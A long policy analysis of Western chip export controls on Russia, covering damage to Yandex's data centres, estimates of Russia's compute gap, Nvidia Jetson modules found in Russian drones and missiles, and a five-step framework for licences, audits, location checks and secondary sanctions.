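*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports Yandex's statement that the Sasovo site had stopped completely, part of Kaluga was out of action and Vladimir was offline. The Moscow Times, citing Benson's article, puts the sites hit in October at roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. The article came out two days before the Balakovo strike, so the true share may be higher. The figure covers data centres of every kind, but three of Russia's best-known AI supercomputers stood in these buildings, so the share of AI computing power at risk was probably much larger.

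Whether the supercomputers survived is disputed. Four specialists told T-invariant that serious damage was likely even if the flames never reached the machines, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Yandex cools its servers with outside air drawn through filters. During a fire, that air carries soot, which conducts electricity and can cause short circuits when it settles on circuit boards. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips to take years.

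Yandex disagreed on 26 October, saying that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex knows the condition of its own machines, whereas the specialists were inferring it from the cooling system, but the company also has customers to reassure. In any case, it had not yet switched the machines back on, and even undamaged supercomputers can't train models without power, cooling and network cables.

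Replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months, and Yandex will have to buy the replacements "on the most expensive market in recent years", according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026), which cites Kommersant's sources. If all three supercomputers were lost, Yandex would need about 1,200 H100s to restore their computing power. Yandex can afford the $37 million these would cost at the lowest Chinese price, but finding that many in Russia would be harder.

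Unrestricted access to chips would shorten the repair, but the buildings would still need fixing. One consultant quoted by Kommersant blamed the expected delay on the worldwide shortage of accelerators. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, but after Iranian drones hit three of its data centres in the Gulf, it said in September that it could not restore access to customers' data at two of them.

The strikes can't explain why Russia was behind before October. In September Gref was already complaining about the lag, and Sberbank released GigaChat 4 six weeks after drones hit its AI hub, presumably because most of the training was finished. The strikes matter more for the models of 2027. They have also made large clusters riskier, because an operator can spread an inference service over many small sites, but a training cluster has to stay in one place, which makes it easy to hit. The Insider's *Replacing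 equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that suppliers expect the cost of protecting data centres to push up cloud prices. That cost would remain even without sanctions.

### How much of the gap belongs to the controls

Part of the 660-fold gap in computing power between Russia and the United States comes from the size of their economies. The American economy is about 12 times the size of Russia's, so the United States would have about 12 times as much computing power even if both countries had the same amount per dollar of output.

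The second part comes from the way American companies dominate AI everywhere. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else. Russia produces almost 4 percent of the economic output of that remaining group. With a proportional share of its computing power, Russia would have about 0.4 percent of the world total, and the United States would have roughly 190 times as much. That is another factor of 16 on top of the difference in economic size. What remains is a factor of about 3.4 that is peculiar to Russia:

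$$660 \approx 12 \times 16 \times 3.4$$

Only the factor of 3.4 can be due to the controls, the war, emigration and Russian interest rates. If parallel imports double the price of hardware and companies have fixed budgets, the controls halve what they can buy, accounting for a factor of 2. Expensive credit might account for another factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of 1.3 would cover everything else, including orders that no dealer could fill, which are also an effect of the controls.

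On these figures, if chips could be sold freely to Russia, it would have two to two and a half times as much computing power as it has now. That would be a very large gain for its developers, but the United States would still have 260 to 330 times as much as Russia, down from 660 times.

The estimate is rough. ITMO's 660 may overstate the gap, because Russian companies keep their data centres secret. The comparison group also includes Japan, Germany and the Gulf states, which are richer than Russia and borrow more cheaply. But the calculation may understate the effect of the controls, because with free access to chips Russia might have bought much more than the average country of its size. Many countries rent computing power from American cloud companies, while Russia requires companies to keep data at home and has its own search engine and language models.

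### Countries that can buy chips

Kazakhstan's income per head is similar to Russia's, but its economy is about a ninth the size. Yet the first cluster that Freedom Holding was ordering in October would be equivalent to about 5,400 H100s, more than four times Yandex's three supercomputers combined. Experts told T-invariant that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November, according to Meduza. That seems premature, since the Freedom cluster was still on order and Sberbank probably has thousands of GPUs it doesn't publicize. But a medium-sized financial group in a much smaller economy could plan a purchase that would be extraordinarily difficult for any Russian company.

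Unrestricted access to chips has not produced many large national models. Kazakhstan's KazLLM and Brazil's first Sabiá models were adaptations of Meta's Llama, and Poland's Bielik started from a model by the French company Mistral. GigaChat 4 is more ambitious than any of these. Russia is short of hardware compared with countries of similar income, but it is not short of models. This suggests that determined developers and a state that wants its own AI matter at least as much as a legal supply of chips.

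This comparison is limited because none of these countries resembles Russia closely enough. Poland is richer and belongs to the EU, Kazakhstan's Freedom Holding can raise money on an American stock exchange, and Brazil never had a company like Yandex. None of them is fighting a major war. Russia already had unusually strong AI companies in 2021, so its lead in models over Brazil or Kazakhstan doesn't show that the controls did no harm.

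### The limit on each capability

Chips are one of several limits on training a frontier model. A Russian company would need the 160,000 accelerators, 400 billion roubles to pay for them and a 190-megawatt site that drones can't reach. Lifting the ban would solve only the first problem. The ban would become decisive if the war ended and the state or a rich partner offered the money.

Chips are probably the binding limit on building a competitive national model, at least for Sberbank. The bank had money to spare, and its remaining engineers were good enough to train GigaChat 4. Gref said in September that Russian developments were otherwise equal to Chinese ones, according to Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the bank's spending supports his claim. At Yandex, war damage may be a tighter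 limit than chips until its supercomputers are running again.

ITMO's experts argue that a model's quality now depends on how well its developers prepare the data and no longer on the amount of hardware. They cite SLAVA, a test of 14,000 questions about history, social studies and geography, on which Russian models took the first six places, according to Компьютерра. Good Russian data clearly helps with these questions, but it would help much less with long software projects, where GigaChat 4 is weakest. The same study also names infrastructure as the main barrier to building globally competitive models.

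Adapting existing models takes so few chips that the controls barely limit it. By the end of 2025, 71 percent of large Russian companies had introduced generative AI in at least one part of their business. Serving those models to everyone is harder. Chips are probably the largest of several limits, because they double the cost of every new server. Expensive credit and the threat of drones add to that cost.

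A shortage of data-centre accelerators does little to limit the weapons in use today, which carry small modules such as the Jetson. Designers may want a larger cluster to train the software, but the models are usually small enough to train on a few ordinary servers.

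## Military AI that needs few chips

The governments that banned chip sales to Russia in 2022 wanted above all to weaken its military. Feldstein and Brauer (2024) write in *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* that the Biden administration designed its sanctions partly to reverse Russia's military modernisation. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study for the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) similarly say that the controls imposed after 2014 mainly targeted the long-term growth of Russia's oil and gas industry, while those of 2022 aimed to reduce Russia's ability to fight in Ukraine and to rebuild its army afterwards. It is hard to weaken Russia's military AI this way, because the software that guides a drone to its target needs very little computing power.

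### How a drone recognises a target

Most drone pilots steer by video over a radio link, and both armies jam these links. A drone that can recognise its own target keeps going after the link fails. Its onboard computer repeats a short cycle many times a second:

1. The camera takes a picture.
2. A program called a detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives each box a score for how sure it is.
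3. The guidance software picks a box and measures how far it is from the centre of the picture.
4. The autopilot turns the drone to bring the box closer to the centre.

The detector does most of the computing. It is a small neural network, trained on labelled photographs to recognise a few kinds of object. YOLOv8s, a popular free detector, has about 11 million parameters, while GigaChat 4 has 708 billion. It does about 29 billion operations for each picture, so at 30 pictures a second it needs

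$$(2.9 \times 10^{10}) \times 30 \approx 9 \times 10^{11} \text{ operations per second}$$

Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano developer kit can in theory do about 33 trillion operations a second, nearly forty times as many. Russian weapons may use a different detector, but the kit has more than enough capacity for a larger one.

| | Jetson Orin Nano developer kit | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $249 | about $30,000 |
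| Power draw | up to 25 watts | up to 700 watts |
| Peak eight-bit operations per second | about 33 trillion | about 2,000 trillion |
| Memory | 8 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |

Sixty of these kits would match one H100's arithmetic speed for half the price. But they would be useless for training a large language model, because each has little memory and an ordinary network port, which is thousands of times slower than the connections between H100s. A drone doesn't need those connections, but its chip must draw little power. An H100 would use more energy in an hour's flight than ten laptop batteries hold.

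Training the detector takes more computing than running it, but still not much. Suppose a developer shows it 100,000 photographs 500 times each. As with language models, training takes about three times as many operations per example as running the finished model:

$$3 \times (2.9 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^5 \times 500 \approx 4 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about a millionth of the compute used to train GigaChat 4. One H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could finish the training in half a day, and a good gaming card could finish it in a few days. Labelling the photographs would probably take longer than the training.

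### What Ukrainian investigators have found

Ukraine's military intelligence service keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons. In March 2026 it listed 5,534 components from 190 weapon units, according to DroneXL (2026). By mid-November it had grown to 6,377 records and 214 units, and nine of the records were for Nvidia products, according to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*. Those nine cover seven kinds of drone and missile. The New York Times reported an eighth, the Molniya. The best-documented cases are these:

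| Weapon | Type | Nvidia hardware | What the hardware appears to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | Attack drone | Jetson module | Seeks and tracks objects |
| V2U | Attack drone | Jetson Orin in a Chinese minicomputer | Recognises objects and can steer towards them |
| Shahed-136 MS001 | Long-range attack drone | Jetson Orin Nano developer kit | Compares camera footage with stored models of targets |
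| S-71M Monochrome | Air-launched cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | Not confirmed |
| Molniya | Attack drone | Jetson Orin | Picks the final target without an operator |

The other parts of these weapons come from many countries. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, could trace only the Lancet-3's power source to a Russian company. The V2U relies mainly on Chinese parts, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. SMG Conferences reports that Russian forces are thought to have used the V2U since February 2025, and much more since May of that year.

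Nine records are a poor guide to how many Nvidia modules Russia uses. As Jackson points out, this is a count of records, not weapons, so one record could represent a single wrecked drone or a type that Russia builds by the thousand. The sample is also biased, because a module is more likely to survive if the warhead fails to explode, and investigators have more reason to publish a new part than a familiar one. A reliable estimate would need a random sample of downed drones, including those without an AI module.

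A computing module found in a weapon's wreckage doesn't prove that the weapon chose its own target. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI.

The evidence for the Molniya is stronger because investigators could examine its software. On 6 July 2026 about six drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its code and see the terrain images it used to navigate. They concluded that an operator had chosen the petrol station and the drone had then selected its own aiming point, probably the propane tanks. Militarnyi's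 *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) adds that the developers had trained the system to recognise parts of petrol stations.

Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who want tighter sanctions. But reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The drones were part of a test that began in May. Until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that a person had chosen.

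The finds prove that modules have kept reaching Russia since the ban. Nvidia released the version in the S-71M a year after it stopped selling to Russia, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*, so that module can't have come from a pre-war stockpile.

### Why small modules are hard to stop

A ban on Jetsons has to stop a very cheap trade. At the $249 price given in iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, a developer kit for each of 50,000 drones a year would cost Russia about $12.5 million. That is roughly half the average yearly value of the Nvidia goods that Yle traced, and the kits would fit in one shipping container. At the lowest Chinese black-market price, the same money would buy 400 data-centre accelerators, about a fifth of what Sberbank probably needed to train GigaChat 4 in three months.

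Jetsons also have many legitimate buyers. Schools use them to teach robotics, and factories use them to inspect products, so an order for 50 looks ordinary, unlike an order for 50 servers with eight H100s each. Nvidia told reporters that used Jetsons are available "through many reseller channels", and it can hardly trace a module that a university sold second-hand.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, says that AI accelerators are export controlled and hardware for running models locally is not. That is roughly true of sales to most countries, but the American rule on Russia has no performance threshold. Nvidia, quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that Jetsons are not available in Russia and that it will cut off any distributor that breaks American export controls. But a dealer in Shenzhen can usually buy them legally, and the offence occurs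 only when someone sends them on to Russia.

By then the Jetson may be inside another product. The V2U's module came in a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer. Nvidia may know that it sold modules to a Chinese manufacturer without knowing who bought the finished computers. Customs data that Reuters obtained from C4ADS list $17.6 million of Nvidia goods that reached Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023, including older Jetson TX2 systems. Jackson notes that these records don't prove that every shipment was illegal.

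Even a perfect ban on Jetsons would probably not deny Russia target recognition. The Rockchip RK3588, a cheap Chinese processor, can in theory do about 6 trillion eight-bit operations a second, more than six times what the small detector needs. Russian engineers would have to rewrite some software and might have to use a simpler detector, so the ban would cause a delay and some loss of quality.

### Ordinary chips and the disputed fall in imports

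Most of the electronics in Russian weapons have nothing to do with AI. The Orlan-10, a drone that finds targets for artillery, has a Texas Instruments chip common in heating and ventilation systems, and its flight controller contains chips found in washing machines. Feldstein and Brauer call such parts "omni-use", because nearly every industry needs them. They reported in March 2024 that Russian imports of transistors and microprocessors fell steeply in 2022 and then returned to pre-war levels. One Russian weapons manufacturer said he had "no problems" getting chips.

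In early 2026, Risinger and colleagues reached a conclusion much less favourable to Russia. They studied the Common High Priority list, the 50 types of goods that Western governments consider most important to Russia's war industry, including integrated circuits, bearings and machine tools. The total value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period.

The two accounts cover different goods and dates, but the difference in their data sources may matter more. Analysts could still get fairly complete Russian customs records for 2022 and 2023, whereas the KSE team had to rely on the exports to Russia that other countries reported. The UAE does not report its exports in enough detail, Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024, and the KSE researchers say their method systematically undercounts evasion. A fall is likely, but it may be much smaller than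 half.

China now supplies about 75 percent of the reported trade, but Hong Kong is the largest source of integrated circuits. Before the invasion Russia bought most of these chips from the Netherlands, about $20 million worth a month in 2021. In December 2021 the figure jumped to $63 million, apparently because Russia was building a stockpile, though the extra $43 million was only about two months' normal supply. Reported shipments from Hong Kong have not made up for the lost Dutch ones. Russia has had less trouble getting bearings and optical parts, which it now buys from countries such as Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Its imports of these have probably fallen little.

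Some routes are easy to disrupt. Monthly Indian exports of a category of goods that includes navigation equipment and digital cameras rose from less than $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that it might penalise them for handling such trade, and by September exports had fallen to $7 million. If the warning caused the drop, it took effect within about two months. Russia then had to find other suppliers, which takes time even when it succeeds.

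### Whether higher costs limit output

The best argument that the controls still hurt Russia's military is that it has to pay more for parts. A July 2026 summary from KSE Institute puts the average premium across all suppliers below 50 percent for most of the war, with a decline in 2025, though Chinese suppliers charge considerably more. The US Commerce Department estimated a premium of 135 percent, but only for microelectronics. The second edition of KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) also found that the volume of common high-priority (CHP) goods Russia imported fell sharply after the controls began.

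These figures can be combined to estimate how many goods Russia still gets. If spending halved and prices rose by 50 percent, the quantity fell to

$$\frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 33\%$$

of its old level. With prices up 135 percent, it fell to about 21 percent. Undercounting means that the real fall was probably smaller, but even half the old quantity would be a serious shortage for an industry trying to expand.

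Yet Russia's weapons production grew faster than many experts had expected, probably in part because weapons factories get scarce parts before factories that make cars or medical equipment. If so, the controls hurt civilian industry more than the army. They may also have kept weapons production from growing even faster, but the import figures can't show how many drones or missiles Russia would otherwise have built.

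A 50 percent premium adds about $125 to the price of a Jetson developer kit, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $20,000 drone. Few factories would cut output because of that. The premium matters more for a very cheap drone like the Molniya, because the module may be a large part of its cost. No published figure shows a Russian factory building fewer drones because it couldn't get or afford Jetsons.

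Unreliable parts are also a problem. Russia has trouble getting military-grade chips that tolerate high temperatures, so its engineers use ordinary ones with heat sinks and thick insulation. The added weight matters in a drone like the V2U, which has a payload of 3.5 kilograms. But reliability matters less in a weapon that makes a single one-hour flight than in a training cluster that must run for months. If one module in ten failed, a drone factory would lose about a tenth of its AI drones.

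The developer kit in the Shahed may be a sign of irregular supply. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) records the retail product that Nvidia sells to people learning to use Jetsons. A manufacturer with a dependable supplier would normally buy the bare modules in bulk and design its own circuit board. But the drone could also have been a prototype, which engineers often build from developer kits.

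Ukraine is a rough comparison because it can buy Jetsons legally. Meduza reports that by the summer of 2026 Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that choose their own targets, around the same time as Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has less money and may be more cautious about removing the operator, so Russia might have been ahead without the controls. But there is no sign that the controls have left Russia far behind Ukraine in this kind of AI.

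### Military uses that need more computing power

Some military work does need data-centre accelerators, but very little is public about how many the Russian army and intelligence services have. RBC-Ukraine says only that the H100s and H200s smuggled through China "could have been used for Russia's military and technological needs". It is still possible to estimate how much hardware the main uses would take.

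Training a model on satellite and drone imagery can take much more compute than training a detector. Meta used about 61,000 H100 hours to train the largest version of DINOv3, a general image model with 7 billion parameters. That is about 2 percent of the chip time DeepSeek needed for V3, and a hundred H100s could do it in less than a month. Meta also published the parameters, so a Russian laboratory could download the model and adapt it. A small trained detector running on one H100 could search an image of all of Ukraine, at half a metre per pixel, in about half an hour. For this kind of search, Russia is probably limited more by the number of satellites taking the pictures than by the number of chips.

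Intelligence analysis with language models could use far more chips. Reading intercepted messages takes fairly little compute, but investigating them with agents takes much more. If 10,000 analysts each kept one agent writing 50 tokens a second, the agents would produce 500,000 tokens a second. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, that would take 500 H100s, and ten agents per analyst would take 5,000. The state could probably find 500 by taking them from other users, but 5,000 would be a large share of the chips that reach Russia in a year.

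Cyber operations are similar, since an agency can run many agents at once to look for flaws in an opponent's software. On the same assumptions, a thousand agents would need only 50 H100s, though the best open-weight models for this work are larger than the one assumed here and would need several times as many. Russia could manage this, but it would be competing directly with defenders who have better models and much more hardware. A drone can recognise a fuel tank equally well whatever computers the other side owns, but a software flaw is useful only until someone patches it. American companies with hundreds of thousands of accelerators can search their own code for flaws on a scale that no Russian agency could match.

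## How to design controls for a state like Russia

The American rule of February 2022 requires a licence for both a $249 Jetson module and a million-dollar AI server, but it has done far more to keep out the servers. An official starting again would first decide what Russia should find hard to do, then work out which goods, customers and countries matter for that. The order is important because early mistakes are hard to repair; inspectors, for example, can't do much about goods that nobody can trace.

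Suppose a neutral neighbour of Russia, which trades freely with both sides, asks the US Commerce Department for permission to import 300 servers with 2,400 Nvidia B300 accelerators, the same size as Freedom Holding's order in Kazakhstan. The cluster would have the computing power of about 5,400 H100s and could repeat GigaChat 4's training run in about four weeks. The country says it wants the machines for its own universities and companies, and it is probably telling the truth.

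### Step 1: choose the capability to limit

Controls could target frontier training, the training of a national model, the large-scale serving of finished models, or AI in weapons. The sanctioning governments care most about weapons, but these are hard to limit because one H100 can train a drone's target detector in half a day. Russia can't afford frontier training, so limiting it is mostly a precaution for now. National models and large-scale serving are better targets because both need a thousand or more data-centre accelerators, and a chip shortage already hurts both.

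Chip controls can't stop Russians from having a good model, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can limit how many people Russian companies can serve. Giving ten million people an assistant that reasons at length takes about 16,000 H100s, which is several years of Russian imports. Officials should therefore aim to limit computing power, for example by keeping any Russian company below the equivalent of 3,000 H100s in one place. If they aimed to limit the quality of Russian chatbots instead, they would fail when the next Chinese model came out.

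The usual mistake is to target all four capabilities. Inspectors then spend their time tracing Nvidia Jetson modules through Shenzhen, and nobody visits the large clusters. The failure would show in the government's own reports, where officials would cite the price of microelectronics one year and the number of sanctioned companies the next, depending on which looked better.

The neighbour's application matters a great deal if the aim is to limit the training of large models, because the cluster would have more than four times the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers. If the aim were only to hinder drones, the official could approve it quickly.

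### Step 2: choose goods that are hard to divert unseen

Suppose that suppliers and customs officers stop a share $q$ of all illegal shipments. A buyer who needs $N$ units then has to order

$$\frac{N}{1-q}$$

of them. If $q$ is a fifth, the buyer orders 25 percent more. For 50,000 Jetson kits, that adds about $3 million to the bill. For 2,400 accelerators at the reported Moscow price of $125,000 each, it adds $75 million, and the company has to make do with a smaller cluster while it waits for replacements.

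Large clusters are easier to spot after delivery. A cluster of 300 servers would use about 4 megawatts and need fast switches and cables that few companies make. Officials should watch this network equipment as closely as the accelerators, since a company needs both to train a large model. An Nvidia Jetson is harder to track because it is useful on its own and may be inside a drone within days of arriving.

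There is still a case for banning the modules, because they guide weapons that kill people and a ban places almost no burden on the sanctioning countries. But most of the inspectors should work on clusters, because Russia has found ways to import even the millions of ordinary chips that its weapons need.

This step fails when sellers or buyers find a product just outside what officials check, as Nvidia did with the H800. The rule on Russia has no performance limit, but inspectors who look only for H100s create one in practice. A sign of this would be a jump in Russian imports of the best unchecked card, perhaps the RTX 6000 Pro, which Selectel already rents out.

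The neighbour's cluster is a good target for controls because it is easy to watch, even through its electricity meter. If consumption fell by half, that would be a good reason to visit, though it wouldn't prove that the servers had gone, because idle chips also use less power.

### Step 3: decide whether to cover renting

If rentals are left unrestricted, the chips stay in a country where the operator can cut off a customer, and American companies earn money from them. But a Russian company that rents a cluster for three months can copy the finished model to Moscow in minutes, and it keeps the model even if the operator then cuts it off. Banning all rentals to Russians closes this route but requires checking every customer, even those who want a single chip for an hour.

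The United States has chosen to cover only large rentals of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

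The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A chip's points are its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second and so scores 15,840. The limit therefore comes to

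$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

That may be a sensible limit for China, whose companies want tens of thousands of chips, but it seems too generous for Russia. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 760 H100s could train GigaChat 4 in a little over seven months. With a limit of 100 H100s, the same run would take four and a half years, and a bank could still run fraud detection or a university its experiments. Sberbank itself couldn't easily use the higher limit because of the asset freeze, but a company that isn't on any list might be able to.

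The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, because the bureau sees little threat in them. An operator can't always tell from outside whether a tenant is training a recommender or a language model, so a dishonest tenant could easily claim to be training a recommender. One sign that the rule is failing would be a little-known tenant that runs hundreds of chips at a steady load for weeks. Another would be a new Russian model whose published size implies more computing power than anyone thought its developer had.

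A limit of 100 H100s would let Russian companies use about five of the 300 servers in the neighbour's data centre. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, but many Russian-owned businesses operate legally in Central Asia, and the neighbour would be more likely to accept and enforce a limit that leaves those businesses some computing power.

### Step 4: set conditions for countries that trade with both sides

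The official can refuse the application, approve it without conditions or approve it with conditions. Refusal guarantees that these 2,400 chips stay out of Russia, but the neighbour may then buy from Huawei or from a dealer who does no checks. Unconditional approval relies on good faith in a country that welcomes Russian money. Approval with conditions is usually the best choice, provided someone checks that they are met.

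The United States has the legal power to set these controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes Kazakhstan and the other former Soviet states of Central Asia. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. If a government tolerates evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing for the whole country.

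#### Licence terms and customer checks

The terms for chip sales to China, which the Federal Register published in January 2026, are a useful model. They capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its shipments to American customers, and they required the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. A limit tied to American sales would be far too high for a small country, so the official could instead tie it to the power supply and customers that the data centre can document.

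Nvidia has reportedly started requiring neoclouds (companies that buy accelerators to rent them out) to provide a list of customers and their needs before it allocates any chips, and it can take chips back if a data centre runs late.

Lists only help if someone reads them sceptically. In most of the alleged Chinese smuggling cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business seemed to need. In one case, according to Chinese financing documents, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which now rents them to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes this. An official wouldn't need much technical knowledge to question such a sale.

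#### Audits

An inspector visits the data centre and compares serial numbers with the licence. If a share $m$ of the servers is missing and the inspector picks $k$ serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

$$1 - (1-m)^k$$

If a tenth of the neighbour's 300 servers were missing, an inspector who checked 30 at random would find at least one gone about 96 percent of the time. With so few servers, the inspector might as well count them all. Sampling is more useful for a company like Megaspeed, whose 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers.

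The formula assumes that the operator doesn't know what the inspector will check, or when. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an American bill on chip tracking requires only "periodic" audits, which would give operators time to move incriminating machines in or out. Rehman has no legal training, and Commerce could still make the audits random, but the objection is a good one. Nuclear inspectors make visits at short notice to prevent this kind of preparation. Auditors also have to go to the right buildings. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators to look for Megaspeed's servers, but two of the eight said they didn't have any of those servers.

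#### Location verification

Chips can also report where they are. In the ping method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes $t$ seconds proves that the chip is no further away than

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometres}$$

If a chip replies to a message within two milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of the sender. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look further away but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Moscow therefore can't pass this test for a city 3,000 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 30 milliseconds, unless someone copies the secret key it uses to sign its messages.

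Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that chip location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to detect a server leaving the country, unless it stays near the border, but not to tell two nearby data centres apart. The checks also can't show who is using a chip. A Russian tenant could log in from Moscow to a chip that passes every location check, so these checks can't replace the limits on renting.

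Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tracking tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer chips than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it would cover the neighbour's B300s, which are Blackwell chips, but not the older H100s that have been reaching Russia.

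In early December 2026, no American law required location checks, but the Chip Security Act would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by a voice vote in March, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The act will therefore probably become law, though negotiators had not yet released the final text.

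Even then, the first checks could be a year away, because the March version gives Commerce that long after enactment to require a security mechanism. It also lets Commerce choose which kind. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, pings and anything else Commerce considers suitable, so Commerce could satisfy the law with a weak mechanism. The text Rehman quotes refers to "destinations of concern", so officials could use it against diversion to Russia as well as China.

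The chip industry has given conflicting answers on whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's staff never put this in writing. Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool on neoclouds suggests that tracking is feasible, at least for newer chips.

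These controls delay honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, who sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". If checks take so long that ordinary customers give up, the conditions amount to a ban. Signs of this would be a growing backlog of applications, or a neighbouring country that stops applying and buys elsewhere.

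The licence for the 2,400 accelerators should require pings from a trusted server inside the country, a customer list Commerce can inspect, and audits at a day's notice. The neighbour would also have to report any server it sells or scraps, since old machines are the easiest to lose track of.

### Step 5: decide how to treat China

Most of the companies that ship Nvidia products to Russia are registered in China, and few of them care about American or European law. The main tool against them is the secondary sanction, a penalty on a foreign company for dealing with a sanctioned country or buyer. It can apply to dealers, the banks that handle their payments, or the manufacturers whose goods they sell.

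Sanctioning small dealers is easy but achieves little, because most of them ship only once. Banks are a better target because they are harder to replace. Indian exports of navigation equipment and similar goods to Russia collapsed after the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks. The same warning should work on large Chinese banks that need dollars, but less well on small ones that do most of their business with Russia.

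#### The Yangjie exemption

Sanctioning a manufacturer does the most damage, but the damage may fall on the side imposing the sanctions. On 23 April 2026 the EU sanctioned Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic Technology, a Chinese company whose chips Ukraine's allies had linked to Russian weapons. Yangjie also supplies ordinary components to European carmakers, which needed them more because of shortages at another supplier, Nexperia. The carmakers warned that their stocks would run out within weeks, according to Techzine's *EU may exempt sanctioned Chinese chipmaker to fill Nexperia gap*.

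Bloomberg Law's *EU to Seek Carve-Out for Banned China Chips to Shield Auto Firms* (2026) reported that by 21 May the European Commission was preparing an exemption. All 27 member states had to agree, and the EU adopted it on 15 June, 53 days after the listing. According to Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts “Mini” Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026), national authorities may allow companies to wind up old contracts with Yangjie until 31 December 2026 and to buy critical components from it until 16 March 2027.

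Yangjie is still on the sanctions list despite the exemption, and it stands to lose its European customers once they find other suppliers. But the EU gave it nine more months of sales and showed Beijing where European industry is vulnerable. If the EU had surveyed carmakers' stocks before the listing, it would have found the problem and could have announced the sanction and the transition period together.

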